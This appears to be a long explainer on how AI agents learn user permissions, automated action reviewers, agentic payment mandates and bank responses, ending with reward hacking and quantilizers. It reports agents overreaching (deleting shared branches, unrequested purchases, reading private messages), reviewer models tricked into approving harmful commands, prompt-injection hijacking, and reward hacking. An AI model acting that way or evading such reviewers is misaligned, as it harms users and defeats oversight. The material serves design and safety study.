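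Accuracy also varied a lot between people and between kinds of data. It averaged 97.6% for the fifth of users who were easiest to predict and 69.7% for the hardest fifth. It was only 49% for one person, who shared data freely with travel and health tools but mostly refused shopping and finance tools, because the model applied the pattern from one area to the other. Across kinds of data, the model predicted every decision about hobbies correctly, but only 59% of those about payment details. Most of its mistakes about payment details were refusals, which are safer than sharing data wrongly.

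The model predicts whether someone will share data, not whether they want the agent to take a particular action. Ines may be happy to let a travel tool see her card number and still not want the flight it has found. The participants also answered questions about imagined tasks, with none of their own data at risk, shortly after the researchers had asked about their privacy concerns. People hurrying to make a real booking may well be less careful.

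### A map of acts to allow, block or ask about

*Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning* (Ou, 2026) applies the same idea to acts such as writing a file or changing a database. Each time the agent proposes an act, the program records the tool, the target and the task, and the user approves or denies the act. Ou assumes that every act has a hidden score *f* for how acceptable the user finds it, and that the user approves it with probability Φ(*f*), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The user approves an act with a score of 0 half the time, and one with a score of 2 about 98% of the time.

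The program can't observe *f*, so it estimates the score from her answers about similar acts. This gives a best guess *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*, which is large when she has answered few similar questions. The predicted probability of approval is approximately

*p* = Φ(*μ* / √(1 + *σ*²))

The agent acts if *p* is above an upper threshold, does not act if *p* is below a lower one, and asks the user if *p* is in between.

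Suppose the thresholds are 90% and 10%. Ines's assistant is deciding whether to save an invoice in a folder where she has approved many similar changes, so *μ* is 2 and *σ* is 0.5. The predicted probability is 96%, so the assistant saves the invoice without asking. It is also deciding whether to share a folder with a new client. Here *μ* is again 2, but it is based on only a few loosely similar answers, so *σ* is 2. The probability falls to 81%, so the assistant asks Ines first.

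The agent infers many permissions from the user's answers about similar acts. If she lets it write to one project folder, that counts in favour of writing to the folder next to it, while her refusal to let it delete a database table counts against emptying one. The agent at first asks before using a tool she has never answered about. Older answers gradually lose influence, so the learned permissions can follow changes in what she accepts.

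No public data set follows one person's approvals through a long project, so Ou tested the method on a simulated supervisor. She made 1,500 decisions about 18 tools, and her tolerance for risk changed suddenly halfway through. In the phase that included the change, the program decided 68% of the acts by itself and got 97.3% of those right. A version that learned about each tool separately was right only about 69% of the time. The full program asked 508 questions, compared with 940 if it had asked about every act. This reduction is useful but falls short of the 85–90% of acts that Ou hoped the agent could approve without asking.

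The program reached 78.4% accuracy on the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable acts when it chose its questions at random, and 76.5% when it asked the same number of questions where it was least certain of the answer. Ou had expected the program to learn fastest with the second method. Asking at random also did better when the supervisor never changed her mind, although the differences were small and varied between runs.

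Ou's explanation is that once the program is confident about a kind of act, it never asks about that kind again, so it can't discover that its estimate is wrong or out of date. After two years of approvals, Ines's assistant would be less likely to ask about the transfers to her brother than about anything else.

A more serious problem, which the simulation leaves out, is that people may tire and stop reading the questions. The simulated supervisor never got tired, and her answers came from the same formula that the program assumes. Ou expects real people to become more permissive as they learn to trust an agent, and gives recent answers more weight partly for that reason. But someone who has stopped reading the questions also becomes more permissive. The formula can't distinguish trust from inattention, so it would give the most weight to recent answers even when the person had barely thought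 about them.

### What people approve when an agent asks

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how people without a background in software supervise an everyday assistant. Each of 113 participants followed an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the tasks participants had given it, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach: phoning the airport, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, deleting an old timesheet, announcing the trip publicly, reading bank transactions, and reading private messages.

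One group approved or denied every act. A second group used automated review, in which a language model had allowed eight harmless acts in advance and sent the other ten, including all those that overreached, to the participant. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five acts fell outside these categories and went ahead automatically.

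| | Approval of every act | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Questions per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on rules and questions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the difference from case-by-case approval remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

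The rules failed mainly because most of them left the decision to the user. Of the participants' 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The "ask" rules sent 199 overreach acts back to the participants, who approved 133 of them. Another 15 went through automatically under "allow" rules, bringing the total for this group to 148.

The wording of the rules was only part of the problem. The spending category covered both the ride and the lounge pass, so neither "allow" nor "never" would have been right for both. But the only private data the agent tried to read that day was data it didn't need, so "never" would have been right for that category, and 23 of 35 participants still chose "ask". They didn't know what the agent would try to read, and "ask" must have looked like the careful choice.

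The participants who had to answer all 18 questions refused the most overreach, so tiredness doesn't explain the result either. Part of the difference in approval rates comes from selection, because people who chose "never" for an act were not asked about it and would probably have refused it. But selection can't explain the gap in overreach blocked, since that figure includes everything the "never" rules stopped. People who have just written rules may feel that the rules already protect them, but this is a guess, and their ratings of how much control they felt did not differ reliably from those of the other groups.

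The experiment has some weaknesses. Yan recruited extra participants for the rules group after the first round, so assignment was not fully random. The gaps were slightly larger among the original, randomly assigned participants, but only 16 of them were in the rules group. The money and messages were also imaginary.

An approved overreach isn't always a mistake. A traveller who hadn't thought of insurance may be glad that the agent offered it, and by saying yes she authorises the purchase. The problem arises when an agent treats that yes as a lasting preference. Before the simulated day, participants said how they wanted an assistant to handle several examples. In 56 cases, a participant in the rules group answered "never" to an example and was later asked about the matching overreach. Participants approved it in 24 of those cases. They may have changed their minds on seeing the details,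 or they may have clicked without much thought. An agent that learned only from answers to its own questions would have recorded the 24 approvals but not the earlier refusals.

Yan suggests using repeated approvals to propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm. If Ines has approved ten messages to the same client, the assistant could ask whether it may always write to that client, and it would gain that permission only if she agreed.

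### When a yes means very little

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve familiar requests without examining them. In Salerno and colleagues' survey of 107 software practitioners, about a third said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, a fifth said they approved them by default, and fewer than half said they read them carefully. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar things: "So after that, I stopped caring." People probably understate such habits. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences.

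A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of requests, and the rate had risen to 97% by August 2026. Even an automated reviewer at OpenAI, which does not get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it reviews. The experiment in which paid testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands is much better evidence of carelessness.

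Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users must have rejected some of those plans because they wanted a better one, so the figures don't measure caution alone. Still, the same people who approve single commands with little scrutiny seem to exercise judgement when the agent asks about its whole approach.

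Careless approvals would mislead an agent that learns from them. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 requests, 50 of them for things the user doesn't want. If she notices the same share of these as the testers did of the dangerous commands, she will refuse about 7 and approve the other 43. Her overall approval rate will then be 99.3%, and the agent will infer that she objects to almost nothing, becoming more certain of this as it gathers more data of the same kind.

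The same weariness can lead users to write explicit rules that are too broad. As of June 2026, about half of the active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule letting it run some commands without asking. Many of these rules let it run any Python program, which amounts to permission for nearly anything, because such a program can delete files or send them to a stranger. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found similar rules among a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI. People who write such rules probably have not considered everything they allow.

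Approving without looking can also be part of a sensible way of working. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong. These users have moved from checking each step to watching the work as a whole. An agent would learn little about any single action from their approvals, and more from their interruptions.

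### How automatic review decides instead

The companies that make coding agents have responded by giving most of these decisions to a second AI model. In Anthropic's system, the agent may read files and edit those inside the user's project without review, since the user can inspect and undo the edits later. The second model reviews riskier actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services. It receives the user's messages and the proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision.

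The reviewing model checks what a command would do and whether the user has authorised it. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (outdated versions of the code), and the agent prepared to delete branches from the shared server. The new system would block this because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine.

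At OpenAI, the coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and needs approval to act outside it. Trębacz and colleagues describe a typical set of 10,000 acts, of which the agent carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox. A reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. In four of those seven cases the agent found a safer way to continue, so the user had to answer only three questions instead of 720. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the same acts still need approval, but from a model instead of the user.

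Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe a similar reviewer at Cursor, which makes a code editor. They mainly instruct the reviewer to be lenient when the stakes are low and cautious when they are high. It can read a script before deciding whether to let it run, because the same short command can be harmless or destructive depending on the script's contents. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations are interrupted.

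*Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes judging a command by a report of its effects. The system keeps the changes only if a reviewer approves them. The reviewer also looks for changes that would take effect later, such as a program set to run when the computer next starts.

These reviewers mostly ignore whether the user has done something similar before. When familiarity matters, it usually means being on a list that someone has written. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, for example, explains that the company's own agents may contact expected websites but need approval for unfamiliar ones.

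Developers' tests of their own products suggest this works fairly well. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that its paid testers saw. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped only 6 that it had allowed. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of overreach by the agent, the reviewer missed 17%. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary acts. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers have tricked it into approving harmful commands and it offers no guarantee of security.

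The 17% that Anthropic's reviewer missed are relevant to learning from past answers. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Sometimes it gave too much weight to a vague instruction, and sometimes to the user's approval of a similar act earlier in the session. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

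Automatic review also helps much less if it refers an act to the user and the user approves it anyway. The model in Yan's experiment identified all seven overreach acts, but participants approved 46% of them. The coding tools avoid part of this problem by having a blocked agent try another approach before they ask the user. The user is also more likely to read the questions when there are only three per 10,000 acts.

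A reviewer that looks for serious harm will let minor overreach through. The agents that altered a README or changed a neighbouring project did nothing dangerous, and the user could have undone their changes. Only her instructions or earlier complaints could have shown that she didn't want them.

### What an approval history is good for

The value of a record of approvals depends on how much damage a wrong guess would do. Suppose the user has approved a kind of act *n* times and never refused it. A common estimate of the chance that she would refuse the next one, Laplace's rule of succession, is 1/(*n* + 2). If an unwanted act costs her *L* and a question costs her *c* in time and annoyance, the agent should go ahead without asking only if *L*/(*n* + 2) is less than *c*, which means that

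*n* > *L*/*c* − 2

The table assumes that Ines would pay 50 cents to avoid a question.

| Loss if Ines did not want the act | Approvals needed before the assistant stops asking |
|---|---|
| €1 (an email moved to the wrong folder) | 1 |
| €10 (groceries she has to return) | 19 |
| €300 (a transfer she is embarrassed to ask for back) | 599 |
| €5,000 (the only copy of a client's files) | 9,999 |

An agent can learn enough from a user's answers in a few weeks to handle low-stakes, reversible acts, but high-stakes or irreversible acts would require more answers than anyone could give in a lifetime. Answers about similar acts can reduce the number needed, as in Ou's method. Careless approvals and changes of mind increase it, and the formula assumes that neither occurs.

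The practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed seem to decide in much the same way. Nearly all were more willing to let an agent read things than change them, and 69% were less willing to let it delete files. Interviewees also considered whether they could restore what they had lost. The researchers recommend that permission requests state whether and how the user can undo the action, which would give a tired user the most important information.

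Asking whether an action is reversible can miss the effect of disclosure. An assistant that reads Ines's private messages changes nothing, but no one can undo its having seen them. A designer should therefore count disclosure as irreversible even when the agent only reads.

A user's past answers are most useful for learning preferences that an agent can't infer from the stakes of an action. Ines's answers can show that she likes aisle seats, wants invoices sorted by client and hates it when the assistant rewrites her emails. She would find it tedious to list all these preferences, and the assistant does little harm if it gets one wrong. It should count only decisions she made herself, and it should protect the record of them, because a list of what she refuses to share also shows what she considers private.

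Refusals deserve more weight than approvals, because a user who clicks through requests without reading them rarely refuses one by accident. But refusals are easy to misread. One of the practitioners refused several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex then stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether that approach respected the refusals. A user who denies access to a password file may object only to opening that file, or to any method that needs the password. Ou's method would extend her refusal to acts that look similar, but another way of getting the password may not look similar, so the agent has to ask which she meant.

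After Ines has approved 24 transfers to her brother, an agent that learns from habit stops asking. An agent that weighs the stakes, using the calculation in the table, would keep asking until it had about fifty years of monthly approvals. Twelve questions a year would cause Ines €6 worth of annoyance, and the first one after her phone call would save her €300.

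## AI shopping agents and the customer's spending profile

Ines's answers are a guide to what her assistant may buy, but her bank never sees them. When the assistant pays a shop with her card, the bank compares the payment with a profile of how Ines shops, even though the assistant now determines the time and the device, and often chooses the shop.

A purchase that is routine for an AI agent can look like fraud. In Daly's *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (2026), Lev Brodsky, chief technology officer of the payments company FinteqHub, gives the example of a purchase made at 3 a.m. from a cloud server, with none of the usual signs of a person using the website. An agent can also fill in a checkout page in a second, and it may choose a shop its owner has never heard of.

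It is unclear how many legitimate purchases banks refuse for this reason. *Merchants losing revenue as fraud systems misclassify AI shopping agents* (nocash.ro, 2026) reports Chargebacks911's claim that such false alarms already cost shops revenue "at scale", but Chargebacks911 sells help with card disputes. Agents' share of shopping is still small but growing fast. The British retailer John Lewis said in September 2026 that 2.5% of searches came from AI agents, up from 0.3% a year earlier.

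### When the profile learns the agent

A bank could stop the false alarms by updating Ines's profile with the assistant's purchases, but it would then be worse at recognising thieves. How much worse is easy to calculate with the scoring method of Cahill and colleagues, which compares how common a feature is in fraud with how common it is for the customer.

Suppose, as before, that 1% of Ines's own purchases and 20% of fraudulent ones are made between midnight and 5 a.m. Suppose also that 0.1% of hers and 30% of fraudulent ones come from a cloud server. The assistant then takes over 60% of the purchases on her card, buying evenly around the clock and always from a cloud server. The share of legitimate purchases made at night rises from 1% to 0.6 × 5/24 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 13%.

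| Feature of a new purchase | Score when the profile covers only Ines | Score once it has learned the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Between midnight and 5 a.m. | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| From a cloud server | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Both | 8.7 | −0.3 |

The bank would at first question both the assistant and a thief, but would later stop questioning either, because a thief running a script on a cloud server gets the same −0.3 as the assistant. A real system also uses other features, such as the shop and the amount, but an agent that searches the whole internet for the best price will make those less predictable too.

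Banks also lose away to spot fraud when customers shop through AI agents. Their fraud controls assume a human behind every session, as Digital Transactions' *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* points out, so signs of automation used to count against a payment. Criminals are interested in AI agents too. Visa's *Agentic Commerce Threat Landscape* (2025) reports that underground forum posts mentioning "AI Agent" rose by more than 450% in six months, although that measures discussion, not fraud.

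### A separate baseline for the agent

The bank could instead keep two profiles, one for Ines and one for her assistant. To tell their payments apart, it would need a reliable mark on the assistant's payments, such as a separate card number or a digital signature. If a thief had only Ines's ordinary card number, the bank would compare his payment with her own profile and score it 8.7. To pass as the assistant, he would have to steal its credentials as well.

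A new agent has no history, so the bank might start with a profile of how the same software behaves for other customers. But an update could change the behaviour of a million agents overnight, and the bank would have to ask the software's maker whether the update or an attack caused the change.

An agent's purchases also depend on what its owner requests, so they may be less regular than a person's. It could properly buy groceries one week and a cello case the next. The separate baseline is most useful for spotting an agent that someone has hijacked through *prompt injection*, planting text that the agent mistakes for instructions. A hijacked agent still has the right credentials, but it might suddenly start buying gift cards. The baseline is little help with an agent that has always made the same mistake.

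### What banks did in 2026

Banks often cannot tell that an agent is involved. Six banks (Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB) published a joint warning on 22 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), one of their concerns was agents that ask for a customer's card details and type them straight into websites. The bank then receives what looks like an ordinary card payment with unusual features.

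The six banks said that customers were keen on shopping agents, but that the technology was developing faster than consumer protection. They want to discuss several proposals with policymakers, including a duty to disclose when an AI agent takes part in a transaction. Disclosure would let a bank keep separate spending profiles for the customer and the agent. The banks also warned that agents might steer people towards payment methods with weaker protection. This is a risk to customers, and also a commercial risk to firms that issue cards.

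In October the concern shifted from shops to bank accounts. CBS News reported in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that US banks had detected personal AI agents inside customers' accounts. JPMorgan Chase and other banks began restricting the agents for fear of unauthorised transactions, according to *US banks block AI agents amid fears of unauthorized access* (Sunil, 2026).

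Royal Bank of Canada (RBC), the country's largest bank, followed on 27 October. It told customers in an article on its website that it would block third-party personal agents from online banking because of fraud and consumer harm, according to PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *加拿大最大银行对AI下封禁令* (2026) that an internal memo cited legal liability and the risk of agents acting beyond what customers expect. An agent can exceed those expectations even when it has the right password and its owner's permission.

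RBC acknowledged that its ban on AI agents might disappoint the small share of clients who use them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026). Bank of Montreal said it did not permit agents either, and MobileSyrup's *Canadian banks blocking AI agents amid security concerns* (2026) reports the same of TD and CIBC.

A block keeps agents' activity out of the customer's profile only if the bank can detect agents that imitate people. RBC's block applies to direct access to its own logged-in services, so it would not by itself stop an agent from entering an RBC card number on a shop's website.

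Other firms are testing ways to accept verified agents. Daly describes two pilots, both for business payments. In one, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates an AI agent before the software firms BILL and Billtrust let it pay an approved invoice. In the other, an agent belonging to the South Korean card company Hyundai Card managed euros in an account with Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit. Kinexys verified the agent's identity and authority, then compared each request with a mandate that Hyundai Card had signed in advance. Kinexys's own agent could carry out the trade, refuse it or pass it to a person.

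Neither pilot involved an agent choosing among unfamiliar shops for a consumer, and Daly gives no figures for fraud or false alarms. The pilots do suggest that the industry is leaning toward limits stated in advance, which the Kinexys test relied on.

### How a signed permission works

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action" as one of AP2's principles. This comes close to rejecting the baseline rule, because the agent must show what the customer agreed to rather than infer it from her past behaviour.

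Suppose Ines wants a particular cello case that costs €279. She asks her assistant to buy it if either of two shops cuts the price to €250 or less in the next month.

1. The assistant drafts two permissions, called mandates. The checkout mandate names the case and the two shops. The payment mandate sets the card, the maximum of €250, the permitted payees and the last date.
2. A separate program, the "trusted surface", displays these terms. Ines approves them with her fingerprint, and the program signs them with a key that the assistant cannot use. The trusted surface must run on ordinary code without a language model, so prompt injection does not work on it. The mandates also include the assistant's own public key, which prevents other agents from using them.
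3. Eleven days later, at 3:12 a.m., one shop drops the price to €229. The assistant fills a basket, and the shop sends back a signed record of its contents and price.
4. The assistant creates a final version of each mandate for this basket and signs both with its own key. Each contains a hash of the shop's record, a short code calculated from the text, so nobody can attach the payment to a different basket.
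5. The credential provider, the firm that supplies the card details, checks the signatures on the payment mandate and compares the payment with every limit in it. If all is well, it releases a payment token for this purchase.
6. The shop checks the checkout mandate against the basket and the list of permitted items. Its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this basket, and takes the money.

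The credential provider might be a digital wallet, a card network or Ines's bank. Whichever it is, the bank that issued her card still decides whether to approve the payment. The bank may receive a signal that an agent took part, and it can still ask Ines to authenticate. The signed permission therefore adds to the bank's fraud model without replacing it.

A mandate can hold several kinds of limit.

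| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Size of one payment | No more than €250 |
| Total budget for repeated payments | €1,200 |
| Frequency and number of payments | Monthly, at most 12 |
| Payees | Two named shops |
| Items and quantities | One case, in either of two models |
| Means of payment | One particular card |
| Date of payment | Between 1 and 30 November |

These are all standing rules, and none depends on what Ines has bought before. Developers may define new kinds of limit, so someone could add "no more than 1.2 times my largest earlier bill". But a firm that does not recognise a limit must treat the payment as failing it, and the customer may then have to return and approve the purchase herself.

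AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* splits the checking between firms to protect privacy. The credential provider sees the amount and the payee, while the shop sees the items. This keeps Ines's shopping list from her card company, but it leaves the shop to check whether it may sell her something, even though it profits from the sale. Anyone settling a dispute can combine the two mandates afterwards.

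The designers assume that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, so they treat every AI agent as a possible attacker. If a planted review causes the assistant to pay €249 when the other shop charges €229, the limits cap the loss. But they may not stop a second purchase. AP2 forbids an agent to sign for another basket under the same mandate unless the first attempt was rejected, but the credential provider, network and payment processor don't have to enforce this. If the assistant's own safeguard failed and nobody else checked, Ines could be charged nearly €500 for two cases.

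The assistant also drafts the terms that Ines signs. If it has misunderstood her and listed a viola case, she has to notice the mistake on the approval screen, and the experiments on permission prompts give little reason to expect that she will.

### One purchase under three designs

The next table shows how each design handles the cello case and a few things that could go wrong with it. It assumes that the assistant often buys at night for similar amounts, and that Ines's own baseline does not yet reflect the assistant's purchases.

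| | Owner's baseline | Agent's own baseline | Signed permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right case for €229 | Bank asks Ines | Goes through | Goes through |
| The right case for €279 | Bank asks Ines | Goes through | Credential provider refuses |
| A viola case for €229 | Bank asks Ines | Goes through | Shop refuses |
| The right case for €229, after Ines has bought one herself | Bank asks Ines | Goes through | Goes through unless she has cancelled the mandate |
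| A thief using Ines's card number at 3 a.m. | Bank asks Ines | Bank applies her own baseline and asks her | No mandate, so the bank applies its ordinary checks |

Checking purchases against the owner's spending profile looks safest here only because it flags everything the agent does. The profile is weak evidence of what the owner wants, since someone who buys cello strings may well want a case, and it is no evidence of what the owner has authorised the agent to do. When the agent pays, the profile also stops being evidence of who is paying, because a mismatch no longer suggests a thief.

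The agent's baseline helps show that the usual agent is at work and that nobody has hijacked it. The baseline contains nothing about Ines's authority, and her preferences affect it only if she corrects the agent's mistakes.

A signed mandate is strong evidence that the assistant has authority to act within the mandate's limits. It also helps establish identity, since Ines authenticated herself when she signed and only her assistant holds the matching key. It becomes weaker evidence of her preferences over time, because Ines wanted the case on the day she signed but may no longer want it. This is why AP2 recommends making mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

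An opinion piece, American Banker's *Banks need to be at the table*, argues that identity should come first because everything else depends on it. That is reasonable for theft, but RBC's worry about agents that do more than their owners expected would remain even if every agent could be identified perfectly. It is probably most sensible to use all three checks: the mandate to limit what the agent may buy, the agent's baseline to catch odd behaviour within those limits, and the owner's baseline to check payments she makes herself.

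### Who pays for an unwanted purchase

Suppose Ines signed no mandate, and the assistant buys a viola case that the shop will not take back. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reports that major US banks are now warning that they may hold customers responsible for an agent's mistakes. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks, sees possible gaps in the law and warns in a white paper that "consumers may be liable for mistakes their agents make" (quoted in Evotek's *Navigating Agentic Commerce*).

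In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers debit cards and electronic bank transfers. It limits a customer's loss when someone else makes a transfer without actual authority and she doesn't benefit from it. But if she gives a person her card and PIN and he takes more than they agreed, the law generally counts the withdrawals as authorised until she tells the bank that he may no longer use the card.

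The Act uses the word "person", and an AI agent is not a person. A court might treat the assistant as a tool, so that Ines made the payment herself, or treat its maker as someone she gave access to. Either way, she would probably bear the loss. She could argue that she never authorised a viola case, but the rule about lent cards makes that argument difficult.

US law on credit cards caps the customer's loss at $50 if whoever used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Implied and apparent authority can both arise from earlier dealings, as in the case of the Kentucky church whose painter hired his brother. If the assistant has ordered from a shop twenty times and Ines has paid every bill, the shop can plausibly argue that it was entitled to trust the next order, so a history of normal purchases could count against her.

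Much of the dispute is about what "authorised" means. In PYMNTS's *Agentic Payments Are About to Break the Meaning of an Authorized Transaction* (2026), Troy Mann of the payments technology company FIS says the question is who gave the machine permission to spend, and whether the bank can prove it. "Authorised" could refer to the access Ines gave her assistant or to the limits she set for it, and the outcome of several cases depends on which meaning is used.

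| What happened | If giving access is enough | If the payment must be within signed limits |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant bought a viola case | Authorised | Unauthorised |
| It paid €279 | Authorised | Unauthorised |
| It paid €249 when the other shop charged €229 | Authorised | Authorised |
| Ines had changed her mind and told nobody | Authorised | Authorised |
| A thief used her card number | Unauthorised | Unauthorised |

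A customer might prefer a third meaning, that she actually wanted the purchase. No bank could check that, and anyone who regretted buying something could blame the agent. Signed limits are a much better test because firms can apply them before the money moves. It would then be fair for a firm that let through a payment outside the limits to bear the loss, as a European provider does when it skips authentication. The agent's maker is best placed to prevent bad choices within the limits, though Google's terms put the cost of those on the user.

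Liability is no clearer elsewhere. European authentication ties each code to one amount and one payee. Ines signed for a range of prices at two shops, so her signature might not count as authenticating the later payment. RBC's guarantee, in *Always Practice Safe Banking*, covers customers who can show they were victims of fraud, theft or trickery, and a simple error by the customer's own software hardly fits that description. In the UK, The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, drawing on a survey of 100 finance and risk managers at online retailers, calls liability unresolved and expects the Financial Conduct Authority's Mills Review to address it.

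AP2 does not assign the loss either. Its first version had an illustrative table that distinguished wrong choices the user had approved from those she had not, according to Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*. The current version supplies evidence for a dispute and leaves the rules for resolving it to others. That evidence may help Ines or her bank, depending on how carefully she set the terms. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the bank must show that a disputed transfer was authorised. If the agent bought a viola case, a mandate for one model of cello case would help Ines get her money back, but a mandate that set only a €250 maximum would help the bank refuse.

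## Limiting an AI to what a human would do: the mathematics

A signed mandate leaves an agent free to choose anything within its limits, and an agent that pursues a goal too literally can choose badly. Suppose Ines tells her assistant to cut her household costs, and its designers score it by how far her monthly spending falls. Cancelling her home insurance would earn a high score. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a program scores well in a way its designers did not want. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the example of a program trained to play a boat-racing game. The program steered in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly and never finished the race.

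One safeguard is to let the program pursue its goal only by acting roughly as a trusted human would. This is close to a mathematical version of a baseline rule. The baseline is a *base policy*, which gives how likely the human is to take each action in each situation, and the program loses points for departing from it.

### Measuring the departure

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If *π*(*a*) is the probability that the program takes act *a*, and *β*(*a*) is the probability under the base policy, then

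KL(*π* ‖ *β*) = Σ *π*(*a*) ln(*π*(*a*) / *β*(*a*))

For each act, the formula divides the program's probability of doing it by the base policy's probability and takes the logarithm. It then averages these logarithms over the acts the program takes. The result, in units called nats, is the average evidence an observer would get from one act that the program, rather than the human, chose it.

Suppose Ines cancels the contract in response to 0.1% of her bills and pays the rest. An assistant that cancels at the same rate has a divergence of zero. One that cancels half the time has a divergence of 2.8 nats, and one that always cancels has a divergence of 6.9 nats. If Ines never cancelled, an assistant that cancelled even once in a million bills would have an infinite divergence.

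Designers can cap the divergence or subtract a penalty from the reward. With a penalty of strength *λ*, the program maximises its expected reward minus *λ* times the divergence. The best policy is then

*π*(*a*) = *β*(*a*) e<sup>*r*(*a*)/*λ*</sup> / *Z*

where *r*(*a*) is the reward for act *a*, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points out that acts with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities as before. If 5% of the base policy's full-mark answers cheat, 5% of the trained program's full-mark answers will also cheat, however strong the penalty. Cheating will become more common overall, because full-mark answers will.

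Choosing *λ* is difficult. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that a strong penalty keeps the program from outperforming its base policy, while a weak one lets it exploit mistakes in the reward. In tests reported in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), there was often no penalty strength that stopped reward hacking without also blocking real improvement.

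The penalty has been a standard part of training language models, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent developers leave it out. It may also be unnecessary if the reward is deliberately pessimistic. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the penalty helped a lot with an ordinary learned reward, but a language model trained on a pessimistic reward did better without it.

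### Picking at random from the best 1%

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different limit, the *quantilizer*, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A quantilizer lists the acts a human might take, weights them by how likely the human is to take them, and ranks them by how well they serve the goal. It keeps the top-ranked acts that together make up a fraction *q* of the total probability, then picks one of them at random in proportion to their weights.

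Suppose *q* is 1%. Discarding 99% of the probability and scaling up the rest makes each remaining act 100 times as likely. In general, no act becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the human. If the human would cause some harm once in a million choices, the quantilizer will cause it at most once in ten thousand. The same limit on the increase applies to every harm, including ones the designer has never thought of. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is probably safe even though nobody has inspected the apples.

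A cap on KL divergence gives much weaker protection than quantilization, because it limits an average rather than each act. A quantilizer with *q* at 1% has a divergence of at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Another program under the same 4.6-nat cap could raise the probability of one harmful act from one in a million to about 38%.

The quantilizer's guarantee covers a single choice. If a harm requires three particular acts in a row and the program quantilizes each separately, the sequence can become 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, times as likely. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this, but then the designer needs to know how likely a human is to follow each plan. MIRI also warns that quantilizers do badly when ordinary human acts tend to have very good or very bad results, and that much depends on how the designer specifies the human's probabilities.

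Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using 380 to 3,835 human demonstrations for each. In every task, the reward differed from the designers' real aim. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but earned its reward for leaning forward. A program that maximised this reward made the robot lean until it fell over.

The quantilizers did better than the maximiser on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation of the demonstrations, the quantilizer using the top 1% did much better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. Pinball was one of these, although it was the only task where the theory gave a useful guarantee. The theory assumes access to the true probabilities of human behaviour, but Carey's programs had only a sample.

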